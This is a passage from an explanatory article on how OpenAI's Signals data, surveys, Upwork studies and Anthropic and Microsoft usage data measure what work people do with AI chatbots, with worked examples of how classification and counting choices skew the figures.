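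That growth in coding is not directly comparable with the US figures for interacting with computers. The Indian statistics that OpenAI listed in the February README cover topics, age, typical gender of first names, work use and type of request, but not work activities. The coding topic also includes students' programming exercises, which the work-activity file should mostly exclude.

India was also the fastest-growing market for Codex, and SMEStreet reported that weekly use there had quadrupled in two weeks. The recorded share of computer work in India could therefore fall even as people there do more programming with OpenAI's products.

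Misclassified personal messages are a bigger problem in countries such as India, Nigeria and Pakistan, where only about a fifth of conversations in the data-donation study were for work. With the classifier error rates assumed above, about 18% of the messages labelled as work are really personal if the true work share is 20%, compared with about 6% if it is 45%. If people in a country mainly use ChatGPT for study or private questions, they could therefore appear to do more teaching, research or advising at work than they really do.

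The effect would be largest for activities that resemble personal use. A student's history question could count as "Research historical or social issues", but few personal messages would count as "Reconcile financial data". Comparisons between India and Germany would therefore be more reliable for activities that people seldom do outside a job.

### Missing countries

According to Rijo, the version 3.0 files cover roughly 150 countries, about twice as many as the 74 on which OpenAI based its finding that work use is spreading. Countries whose users send few messages are the most likely to be missing.

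This could bias the trend in either direction. In countries where ChatGPT is new, early users may all come from a few professions, and work use could quickly spread to more activities as others join. But if most newcomers don't have office jobs, they may send few work messages, mostly for simple writing tasks. The data from the 74 countries provide little evidence on either possibility.

Some countries are missing because OpenAI does not offer its products there. In February 2026, OpenAI listed these countries as Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. China's absence matters most because it has the world's largest workforce and many of its own AI models. An average across the 74 countries is therefore not an estimate for the world's workers, or even for all workers who use AI.

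Researchers could reduce some of these problems by comparing countries that share a language, such as Germany and Austria or Brazil and Portugal. The classifier's difficulties with German should affect Germany and Austria similarly, and fewer differences would come from translation. If researchers also chose countries with similar age patterns and compared them in the same quarter, language and age would be less likely to explain any remaining difference in an activity's share. That difference could come from the jobs people do, or from which of them use an individual ChatGPT account.

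## How ChatGPT's work use compares with the jobs people hold

OpenAI compared the work people use ChatGPT for with the jobs Americans hold. Planning and decision-making accounts for 39.6% of work use but only 9.3% of workers. A catch-all category that includes driving vehicles accounts for 2.4% of work use and 43.1% of workers.

The planning group is much larger than "Making decisions and solving problems" alone. It probably corresponds to the next level up in O*NET, reasoning and decision making, which also includes "Thinking creatively". Those two activities add up to 37.2% in the US data for early 2026. If OpenAI used this group, the 39.6% includes a good deal of editing and design work.

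The 9.3% figure depends on how OpenAI assigned workers to activities. Almost every job involves some planning, so counting workers under every activity they perform would put most of the workforce in this group. Since the figure is low, OpenAI probably either assigned each worker to one main activity or divided each job among several activities.

These two methods can give different results. For example, a restaurant chain might have 10 managers who spend 60% of their time planning and 90 cooks who spend 10% of theirs on it. Planning would then be the main activity of 10% of the staff but take up 15% of the staff's total time. If planning made up 40% of the chain's ChatGPT messages, its share of messages would be four times its share of work by the first method and 2.7 times by the second.

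The comparison also matches shares of messages with shares of workers. When a lorry driver asks ChatGPT to word an accident report, the message counts as documenting information, not driving. In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, 43 have driving, cleaning and similar jobs and send one work message a week each, while the other 57 send ten each. The 43 workers would send 7% of the messages. If two-thirds of those were about paperwork and emails, messages about physical tasks would make up 2.3% of the total, which is close to OpenAI's 2.4% but only a third of these workers' share of use.

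The gap is good evidence that people bring desk work to ChatGPT far more often than physical work. It doesn't show that people in planning jobs use ChatGPT four times as much as expected from their share of jobs, or that drivers hardly use it. It is also little evidence of which jobs are at risk, because other technology, such as self-driving lorries, could replace workers whose tasks rarely appear in ChatGPT.

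### From an activity to jobs and wages

A researcher can link an IWA to employment by using O*NET to find the tasks under it and the occupations that list those tasks. O*NET's occupation codes are based on the Standard Occupational Classification, which US government statistics on jobs and wages also use, so the researcher can then add up the jobs in those occupations or calculate their average wage.

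Bick and colleagues give the figures to try this for "Edit written materials or documents". The number of jobs in the table is based on the total of 148 million US jobs in OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a framework that covers 921 occupations.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT chats classified as editing | More than 15% |
| Share of US workers in occupations for which O*NET lists editing | 2.4% |
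| Jobs in those occupations | About 3.6 million |
| Share of chats ÷ share of workers | More than 6 |

Bick and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to how O*NET lists tasks. People in most occupations edit as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document, and O*NET lists only the larger task. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph may therefore add to the total for an activity that O*NET doesn't link to lawyers. This is a better explanation than the literal reading of the row, which is that a small group of editors and similar workers uses ChatGPT very heavily.

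Even a complete list of occupations would not reveal who sent a message. The chance that someone asking about an activity has a particular occupation is:

P(occupation | activity) = P(activity | occupation) × P(occupation) ÷ P(activity)

Here P(occupation) is the occupation's share of work messages. Employment statistics give its share of jobs, which can be very different. Signals gives P(activity) for a country and quarter, but not the other two terms on the right.

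For example, two hypothetical occupations share an activity. One has 100,000 workers who earn $70,000 a year, and the other has 400,000 who earn $50,000. Splitting 1,000 messages in proportion to the number of jobs assigns 200 to the better-paid occupation and 800 to the other, with an average wage of $54,000. But if each better-paid worker sends ten times as many of these messages as each lower-paid worker, the correct split is about 714 to 286, and the average wage is about $64,300. Using only job counts would then misidentify which occupation sends the most messages and understate the average wage by about $10,000.

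The most common activities are the least useful for identifying a sender's occupation. OpenAI's 2025 study found that getting information and making decisions were among the leading activities across job roles, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. A rare activity, such as preparing a patient's medication record, would narrow down the occupation much more, but OpenAI often leaves such activities out.

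The mismatch can also affect studies of employment. Other economists have used chat data to estimate which occupations are most exposed to AI, but Bick and colleagues think those estimates are probably inaccurate. If editing jobs decline while editing messages increase, the two trends could look connected even if lawyers and managers send most of the messages.

OpenAI's framework sorts occupations by whether they face automation risk, reorganisation, growth or little disruption. It accounts for factors that usage data can't measure, such as whether customers want a person and whether lower costs increase demand. According to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), data-entry keyers, bookkeepers and others in the jobs most vulnerable to automation already use AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as less exposed workers do. They still use it for only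 a fraction of what it could do in theory.

### Messages matched to job roles

OpenAI has more direct evidence for people who gave their department or role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, its subscription for companies. In July 2026, Chin and Richmond matched these roles to more than 800,000 work-related messages from the same US users' individual accounts. The users fell into eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales.

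The researchers used O*NET to determine which detailed activities belong to each occupation. An activity belongs if O*NET links it to the occupation or if its name is close enough in meaning to that of a linked activity. Software scores this similarity on a scale where 1 is the closest match, with a cut-off of 0.80. Activities that resemble the work of most occupation groups count as generic. The researchers also adjusted some activities by hand and classified editing as generic.

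| Type of message | Share of work messages |
|---|---|
| Generic | 61.5% |
| Within the user's occupation | 21.8% |
| Associated with another occupation | 16.8% |

The 16.8% share rises to 43.5% if generic messages are left out (16.8 ÷ (16.8 + 21.8)). The widely quoted 43.5% therefore describes the same messages as the 16.8%, but as a share of occupation-specific messages only. Those make up less than two-fifths of these people's work messages.

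Among customer experience staff, 77% of occupation-specific messages were about work from other occupations. The share was 75% for designers, 69% for human resources, 56% for legal staff and 53% for marketers, and below half for engineering, finance and sales. Marketing tasks were the most common outside their own occupation, averaging 8.9% of work messages in the other groups, followed by engineering tasks at 7.4%. Design tasks averaged 1.7%.

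Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in all seven groups outside finance. Troubleshooting computer applications was likewise among the top three engineering tasks in all seven groups outside engineering.

#### What counts as someone else's job

Some of the boundaries look too narrow. Chin and Richmond treat discussing products with customers as customer experience work, but many marketers would consider it part of their own job. This task made up 70.8% of the customer experience messages that marketers sent. Communicating with government agencies counts as legal work, although an office manager has to do it to renew a business licence.

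The results also depend on how the researchers handle overlap between occupations. They report that 11% to 30% of messages cross a boundary, depending on which of the eight groups sent them, but elsewhere report that 35.2% of designers' messages involve other occupations' work. The second measure assigns each activity to the single occupation it fits best, so it probably counts some tasks within design's boundary as marketing or engineering work.

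O*NET may also be out of date. Chin and Richmond cite earlier research that found that much of the long-run change in work happens within existing job titles. If marketers were already writing simple web code in 2019, but O*NET did not list it, their ChatGPT messages about code would look like a new kind of work. OpenAI acknowledges that descriptions of past jobs will become less accurate if AI changes who does which tasks.

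OpenAI's summary of the study, *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), suggests that a substantial part of work use comes from people expanding their roles. The full report is more cautious because it has no information on how the same people would have divided their work without AI. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* also notes that the analysis can't separate new work from duties people already had. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, nevertheless told Axios that boundaries between jobs "are likely already becoming more flexible due to AI".

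#### Who is in the sample

Everyone in the study had given a role for a ChatGPT Business account, so the sample leaves out people whose employers don't pay for one, as well as nurses, teachers and most other workers outside the eight groups. Chin and Richmond warn against applying the results to the whole US workforce or to Enterprise users.

Having two accounts could also inflate the share of outside tasks. For example, an engineer might send 100 messages about engineering and 20 about marketing, so that 17% concern another occupation. If 80 of the engineering messages and 5 of the marketing messages go through the company account, the individual account is left with 20 and 15, and 43% of its messages concern another occupation. The study analyses only individual accounts, so it can't rule out this explanation.

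Another choice lowers the figure. The researchers exclude messages about specialised work outside the eight occupations, such as healthcare, although these messages also cross a boundary. If they had excluded 50 messages for every 1,000 they kept, restoring them would raise the share from 43.5% to about 46%.

Among users in the middle half by number of messages, outside tasks made up 18.9% of work messages in ChatGPT Business workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100. Someone in a small firm may turn to ChatGPT because there is no lawyer or designer to ask. But people in small firms have always done a wider range of jobs, which would produce the same difference. Among the heaviest users, the share did not decline steadily with workspace size. The number of seats also may not reflect company size, since a company may buy far fewer seats than it has employees.

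### Whether people return to outside tasks

In its next study, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), published in September, OpenAI followed people over time and argued that jobs could broaden without a change of title if tasks from outside them became regular responsibilities. The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million work-related messages from US users between April and July 2026, again using roles from ChatGPT Business. An article by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), gives the main figures.

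Messages about outside tasks were on average 20 characters, or about three or four words, shorter than those about people's own work. They more often included examples and background, and slightly more often asked ChatGPT to check something. The researchers interpret this as borrowing expertise, because the users seemed to want a finished result more than a lesson in how to produce it. But such a small difference in length is weak evidence of what someone wants to learn.

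The study also followed a panel of about 6,200 workers. Outside tasks that they had already tried rose from 13.1% of their AI work activity in April to 25.9% in July. Some increase is built into this measure, because a task first tried in April counts as "previously tried" from May onward.

The table compares the panel with hypothetical workers who always spend 28% of their activity on outside tasks. In April, half of that activity goes to tasks they have tried before. The share that goes to untried tasks then halves each month, as they have fewer left to try.

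| Share spent on previously tried outside tasks | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's panel | 13.1% | 20.5% | 24.0% | 25.9% |
| Invented workers | 14.0% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 26.3% |

The two rows are almost the same, although the invented workers do no more outside work in July than in April. OpenAI's figures could still reflect real growth, but they would look similar without it. The total share of outside tasks, including new ones, would be a better test because it doesn't rise automatically.

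July's 25.9% is also higher than the 16.8% that the earlier study found for all outside tasks, new or repeated, so the two percentages probably have different bases. The later one may leave out generic messages or count tasks instead of messages, so the difference may not reflect a real increase.

#### Habits or existing duties

A separate comparison avoids the problem of the growing list. Workers who used ChatGPT for a particular outside task in one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for the same task the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers without that history.

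This could be because trying a task once makes people more likely to return to it, or because their jobs already included the task. In a hypothetical office of 100 people, 20 have always handled payroll and have a 40% chance of asking ChatGPT about it in any month. The other 80 have a 5% chance, and nobody's past use affects their later use. In a typical month, eight people from the first group and four from the second ask about payroll. These 12 people have a 28% chance of asking again the next month, compared with 10% for everyone else. That gap is about as wide as the one OpenAI found, but here it comes entirely from differences in people's jobs.

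Comparing similar workers helps only if their relevant duties are similar, and two people with the role "human resources" may have quite different duties. A stronger test would give randomly chosen workers a prompt or a short lesson on a task outside their occupation, then check whether they kept using ChatGPT for it.

Workers were only slightly more likely to use ChatGPT for an outside task after a colleague had done so. If someone at a workplace had used it for an outside task, 3.1% of the other workers used it for that task the next month, compared with 2.5% at workplaces where nobody had. The gap may not come from workers copying one another, because people at the same company also share customers, deadlines and software.

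Workers were much more likely to keep using ChatGPT for some tasks than for others. After first using it to communicate with clients, 54.1% did so again the next month. The figure was 44.2% for advertising copy and 37.3% for marketing materials, but only 15.0% for explaining financial information to clients and 9.9% for legal research. 财联社 suggests that people are more careful in law and finance, where mistakes could have serious consequences. Some tasks probably also come up less often, since a salesperson writes to clients every week but may have a legal question once a year.

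### Freelance work on Upwork

Freelance marketplaces record what clients will pay people to do, which ChatGPT messages don't. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork released a study of job postings and contracts on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The study also compares the work clients hire freelancers to do with the tasks people bring to ChatGPT. The researchers found that demand for freelance services was shifting, and that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways.

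To study pay, they compared AI-related postings with others in the same subcategory of work and the same month. This prevents a general difference between, say, programming and translation from driving the result. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports three differences:

| Measure | Difference for AI-related work | Example |
|---|---|---|
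| Budget for a fixed-price project | About 52% higher | $1,520 instead of $1,000 |
| Midpoint of the posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher | $40.60 instead of $40 |
| Hours in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | About 41% more | 28 hours instead of 20 |

The figures suggest that AI-related projects are larger but pay little more per hour. A contract with 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would cost the client about 43% more. This is only a rough check on the 52%, because the three measures come from different samples, and posted budgets and rates are not freelancers' actual earnings.

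The price and hours data end in April 2026, and the researchers removed the most expensive 1% of postings so that a few very large projects would not distort the averages. The hours figure covers only hired contracts with some recorded time, so it would not show whether AI-related contracts more often ended before any work began.

The study also doesn't show that AI made the projects larger. A client with a big project may have more reason to mention AI in the posting than a client with a small one. Adjusting for subcategory doesn't remove this difference, because one subcategory can include both a one-page website and an online shop.

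SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a separate study of Upwork by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the job categories where AI can do the largest share of the work. Freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their posted hourly rates became more useful.

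Both sets of findings can be true because they describe different groups of jobs. Siddiq and Zhang look at all hiring in categories where AI can do much of the work, while the higher budgets are for AI-related postings. For example, clients in a hypothetical category post 1,000 jobs at $500 each, and then the number of postings falls by 7% to 930. Of those, 93 are AI-related and have budgets of $760, which is 52% higher. Total budgets fall by about 2%, from $500,000 to $489,180, but freelancers who don't get the AI-related jobs are left with 837 postings instead of 1,000.

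## How the figures compare with surveys and other companies' data

Signals has no data on workers who don't use ChatGPT, and it doesn't record the occupations of those who do. A US survey by Bick and colleagues covers both. The researchers asked people what their job was, which tasks it involved and which of those tasks they used AI for. The survey includes any AI product people know they are using, so it also covers work on company accounts and in other firms' tools. David Deming, one of the four researchers, is also an author of the Signals dataset.

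### How the survey works

The Real-Time Population Survey has run online since 2020 and covers US adults aged 18 to 64. Bick and colleagues use four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each. Respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people who take surveys for payment. The panel isn't a random sample of the population, so the researchers set targets for characteristics such as age, education and income, and weighted the answers to match the US government's monthly household survey of employment.

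People who take online surveys may still be more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and education, which would inflate the figures for AI use. Reassuringly, ChatGPT adoption in this survey is close to the result of a 2024 Pew survey that sampled random addresses and included people without internet access.

O*NET lists roughly two thousand detailed work activities, too many to ask each person about, so the survey software identifies each respondent's occupation and shows the ten activities that O*NET rates as most important to it. Respondents select the ones they do, 4.7 on average. Those who use AI at work then select the activities they regularly use it for. The adoption rate for an activity is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it.

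In May 2026, 45% of workers used AI for their jobs and 55% of adults used it outside work, while 38% of adults used it for neither. Both kinds of use had become more common since August 2024. Since November 2024, average weekly time spent using AI had stayed flat among people who used it at work and had risen slightly among those who used it outside work.

More people are using AI at work for about the same number of hours each, so total work use has grown. This supports the earlier estimate that work messages grew even as their share of ChatGPT use fell. Personal hours rose only slightly, which suggests that, at least in the United States, more personal use per person may not fully explain the fall in work's share. But messages can increase more than hours do, since a quick personal question may add a message and hardly any time.

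### Widespread but shallow use

Bick and colleagues describe AI use at work as widespread but shallow. It reaches most occupations, but in most of them many workers don't use AI.

| Adoption rate | Share of occupations | Share of detailed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
| Above 50% | About 40% | Less than 3% |
| Above 70% | About 16% | None |

Computer and information research scientists have the highest rate of AI use of any occupation, 87.3%, and animal caretakers have the lowest, 5.3%. Among tasks, the highest rate is 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Several tasks have a rate of zero, including driving trucks and preparing treatment areas for patients. Some of these rates could be based on as few as 20 answers, the minimum the researchers set. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 20 would contain no AI users about 12% of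 the time.

Rates of AI use are higher for occupations than for tasks because a worker who uses AI for any part of the job counts as a user. Suppose everyone in an occupation does the same five tasks, and 40% of them use AI for each one. If using AI for one task were independent of using it for the others, 92% of the workers would use AI for at least one task.

Some people use AI throughout their jobs, while others with similar work hardly use it. The task alone explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. The task and the worker together explain 44%.

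Signals does not show this variation. If requests for legal documents make up 3% of a country's work messages, they could come from most of its lawyers or from a small group who use ChatGPT all day.

People may find more uses for AI over time, which could help explain why the ten most common work activities make up a smaller share of ChatGPT use. In the survey, workers who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after adjusting for occupation and the number of tasks in their job. But the longer-term users may have been keener on AI from the start.

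To reduce this problem, Bick and colleagues used the typical adoption rates of each worker's other tasks to predict the worker's AI use for those tasks. A 10-point increase in predicted use for other tasks was associated with a 5- to 7-point increase in use for the task in question. The estimate became too imprecise to be useful when they compared only people in the same detailed occupation, so differences between occupations could still explain part of the result.

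### Why counting workers and counting messages give different rankings

In the framework that Bick and colleagues set out, the number of messages about a task depends on three things:

messages = workers who do the task × share who use AI for it × messages per user

The survey measures the first two terms separately. A log of messages gives only the product, which can put tasks in a different order. In an invented company, 20 people review contracts and another 20 write product descriptions:

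| | Reviewing contracts | Writing product descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who do the task | 20 | 20 |
| Workers who use AI for it | 12 | 4 |
| Adoption rate | 60% | 20% |
| Messages per user each week | 2 | 15 |
| Total messages each week | 24 | 60 |
| Share of messages | 29% | 71% |

Suppose twelve people use AI for contracts and four use it for product descriptions, but those four keep asking for new versions. Contracts would rank first in a survey of how many people use AI for each task, while product descriptions would rank first in a message log.

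The number of people doing a task also affects its share of messages. If the company hired 60 more people to write product descriptions and they used AI in the same way as the first 20, that task would account for 91% of messages, but its adoption rate would still be 20%.

To compare their survey with chat logs, Bick and colleagues convert the survey results into shares. Each worker who uses AI for a task counts once for that task, however often they use it. In the original example, contracts would have a share of 75% (12 ÷ 16). This makes the comparison fairer because the shares reflect how many people do each task, but it can't correct for how many messages each person sends.

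### Why so many chats count as editing

Even if every task took the same number of messages, the survey and the logs would probably give different results, because O*NET's task names often combine what someone does with its purpose in their job. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks AI to help analyse data for a research project. O*NET lists "Research topics in area of expertise" for economics professors, and that task includes analysing data. A classifier without information about the user's occupation could instead label the request "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which O*NET doesn't list for that occupation.

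Similar messages from accountants and market researchers could end up in the same category. Messages from many occupations would then count toward activities with general names instead of activities named after a purpose. If this is the main problem, a few general activities should have much larger shares in the logs than in the survey, with the losses spread over many others.

The data fit this prediction. Bick and colleagues squared the difference between each activity's share in the survey and its share in ChatGPT, then added up the results. The ten largest squared differences made up 97.3% of the total for activities with a higher share in ChatGPT, and 67.0% of the total for those with a lower share. Editing alone, which made up 15.1% of ChatGPT messages and 0.1% of AI use in the survey, accounted for about half of the combined total.

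The opposite is true of "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures". Occupations that include this activity employ 43% of US workers, and a third of those who do it use AI for it, which makes it the largest activity in the survey. But its share of ChatGPT messages rounds to 0.0%. A manager who asks ChatGPT to plan a team meeting or rewrite a staff notice may well be directing operations, but the message looks like scheduling or editing.

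The survey's 0.1% for editing is also a poor estimate of how much editing people do with AI, because respondents can only select from ten activities for their occupation. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT mainly to tighten paragraphs may never see editing as an option. Earlier rounds asked about basic activities without O*NET's list, and writing was the most common use of AI at work, as it was in ChatGPT. The editing figure in Signals is therefore plausible as a description of what people ask for.

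Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats into different categories based on basic activities. OpenAI's study of job boundaries already treats editing as generic. But new categories would lose O*NET's direct link to employment statistics.

### Comparing ChatGPT with Claude and Copilot

Bick and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with two other chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The ChatGPT figures come from the February release of Signals. The Copilot data come from *Working with AI*, the 2025 study by Tomlinson and colleagues, which Microsoft had not updated by August 2026.

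| | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts once | A message | A conversation | A conversation | A worker using AI for a task |
| Original categories | IWAs | O*NET tasks | IWAs | Detailed work activities |
| Largest IWA | Editing documents (15.1%) | Designing computer systems (16.7%) | Gathering information (23.2%) | Directing operations (4.1%) |
| Share of ten largest IWAs | 53.0% | 46.0% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
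| Correlation with survey | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 | – |

Use is much more concentrated in all three logs than in the survey. Counting messages can't be the only reason, because the Claude and Copilot studies count conversations. Overly general labels probably contribute. The survey's method also makes AI use look more evenly spread than it is, because a worker who uses AI for editing fifty times a week and for scheduling once adds equally to both tasks.

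The correlations with the survey are low partly because a few very large activities dominate the calculation. When Bick and colleagues compared only the rank order of the 332 IWAs, the correlation between ChatGPT and the survey rose from 0.11 to 0.40. The rank correlation between any two chatbots was at least 0.62. The ranking of activities from common to rare is therefore broadly similar in the three logs, even though each has a different activity at the top.

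#### Differences in users and products

Claude is used heavily for software largely because of who its users are. In the June report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude use. About 30% of them worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. The sample excludes people with fewer than five sessions and is only 12% women, so it doesn't represent all Claude users. But Anthropic reports that computer and mathematical occupations make up a similar share of Claude use.

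Copilot's high share for gathering information probably has more to do with the product than with how much research its users' jobs involved. Bing Copilot was part of a search engine, so people came to it to look things up. The same person could use Copilot to find a supplier and ChatGPT to write to them.

Anthropic classified 35% of conversations in Claude's chat and in Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. In Signals, about 68% of messages are not for work, but that includes coursework, which Anthropic puts in a separate category. Coursework would have to make up about a third of Claude conversations for Claude's weekday non-work share to match the Signals figure. That seems too high, so work probably makes up a larger share of use on Claude than on individual ChatGPT accounts.

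The companies also separate business use differently. Signals leaves out enterprise accounts, Codex and the API. The June Anthropic report gives separate results for chat and Cowork, for the coding tool Claude Code, and for the API. API traffic comes mostly from businesses, according to an earlier summary of the index (Anthropic, 2026). Bick and colleagues used older Claude data, from March 2025, that exclude employer accounts. Those data also predate Anthropic's distinction between work, personal use and coursework, so personal chats could affect the comparison with a survey about jobs.

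#### Differences in method

The June report shows how much the choice of unit could matter. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat and Cowork involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session with the same result had a single human prompt. A count of messages, like the one in Signals, would give the conversation 13 times as much weight as the session.

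The number of categories has an equally large effect on how concentrated use appears. Anthropic sorts conversations into O*NET's individual tasks, which number more than 19,000. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. In Signals, the ten most common of the much broader IWAs fell from 56.0% to 51.1% of work messages over six quarters. Most of the gap between the two companies' figures comes from Anthropic's finer categories. When Bick and colleagues converted the March 2025 Claude data into IWAs, the top ten made up 46.0%, not far below ChatGPT's 53.0%.

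Both companies found that use was becoming less concentrated, which makes OpenAI's finding more believable. But their data cover different periods and users, and the trend on both platforms could be the result of programming moving to separate coding tools.

Anthropic's reports before June 2026 also covered a shorter period than Signals, each using conversations from about a week. *Learning curves*, the March report (Anthropic, 2026), sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February. Seasonal tasks can easily distort a sample that short. In the June data, which Anthropic collected continuously, tax-related requests were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. Signals averages over a whole quarter, which smooths out such peaks but hides their timing.

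Differences in labelling probably exaggerate the contrast between Claude and ChatGPT. "Design computer or information systems or applications" makes up 16.7% of Claude use in Bick and colleagues' conversion but only 0.5% of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI's instructions give fixing a database error as an example of "Program computer systems or production equipment", a separate IWA. Similar coding requests could therefore count as programming in the ChatGPT data and as software design in the Claude data.

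Broader categories can remove this kind of disagreement, but they can also hide real differences. When Bick and colleagues grouped the IWAs into nine categories, the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude rose from 0.38 to 0.94. At that level, O*NET puts both editing, ChatGPT's largest activity, and software design, Claude's largest, under reasoning and decision making, so people appear to use the two products in almost the same way.

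Comparing products more precisely would require running one classifier, with the same instructions and unit of analysis, on conversations from each. Any remaining differences would then be more likely to come from the products and their users.

#### Managers who don't ask about management

Anthropic's linked survey gives some direct support to the argument that a chat's subject is a poor guide to the user's job. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. This gap may exist because managers are more likely than other users to answer surveys, or because they use Claude less often. Anthropic interprets it as a sign that managers use Claude for tasks other than management, which fits Bick and colleagues' findings.

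This also affects what Anthropic's data can show about wages. The company matches each work conversation to the occupation whose workers typically do the task, then compares that occupation's wage with the amount of text Claude processed and generated. For example, conversations about marketing managers' tasks involved about 2.5 times as much text as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn about twice as much per hour ($80 compared with $37). But if a marketing manager asks Claude to shorten a paragraph, the conversation may count as an editor's. The comparison is therefore good evidence that tasks associated with better-paid jobs use more computing power, but weaker evidence that better-paid people use more.

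### Who can check the figures

OpenAI decides which accounts to include in Signals, which activities to publish and which results to highlight. The main finding of the October release, that work use is spreading to more activities, suits the company's commercial interests.

Publishing the full tables gives OpenAI less control over the conclusions people draw. Outsiders can find results that the announcement left out, such as that the work share fell below a third. They can also use OpenAI's instructions to classify other conversations, and its description of the method to estimate the effect of the noise added for privacy.

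Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied these methods correctly to the original messages. If a software fault had excluded every message with an attached file, requests to summarise reports or analyse spreadsheets would be too rare in the data, but the shares would still add up to 100%. The published instructions wouldn't reveal the mistake. Nor would OpenAI's own test of the classifiers on public conversations, because it doesn't involve the sample.

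Researchers can use an outside survey to catch some errors of this kind. If Signals had shown almost no use of ChatGPT for writing, the Real-Time Population Survey would have given them good reason to doubt it. Smaller errors would be hard to notice because the two sources differ so much in what they count. For example, a five-point mistake in the share for editing would be hard to detect within a 15-point gap between the sources.

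Bick and colleagues' paper is also outside research using Signals data, but it isn't fully independent of OpenAI's work, because Deming helped create the dataset that the paper criticises. His involvement gives the criticism some weight, since he knows the data well and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. The paper's funders were the Walmart Foundation, Harvard Business School's AI institute, the Russell Sage Foundation and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

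*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use, has co-authors from Columbia Business School and the Wharton School. The paper discloses that they worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI. Payment doesn't make the results wrong, but their participation isn't an independent check.

Some economists see a clear use for company data despite these limits. At a panel that OpenAI hosted in April 2026, before the October release, Daniel Rock and Gregor Schubert joined two of the company's economists to discuss how usage data could improve on exposure scores, which predict the jobs AI is most likely to affect. The panelists also argued that widespread use of AI doesn't automatically lead to job losses. Bick and colleagues' results show why exposure scores alone are not enough. Based on one widely used set of scores, 54% of receptionists and information clerks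 would be expected to use AI at work, but only 7.6% do.

Other companies' data have the same weakness as OpenAI's. In its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) explains that it produces its measures by having Claude answer questions about transcripts that outsiders can't read. If both companies' models tend to choose general labels, the ChatGPT and Claude data could agree and still be wrong about the same jobs.

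OpenAI could extend the test on donated conversations to its own users with a linked survey like Anthropic's. It could ask a random group of users for their occupation and for permission to check their messages, and outside researchers could then publish the error rates for each occupation.
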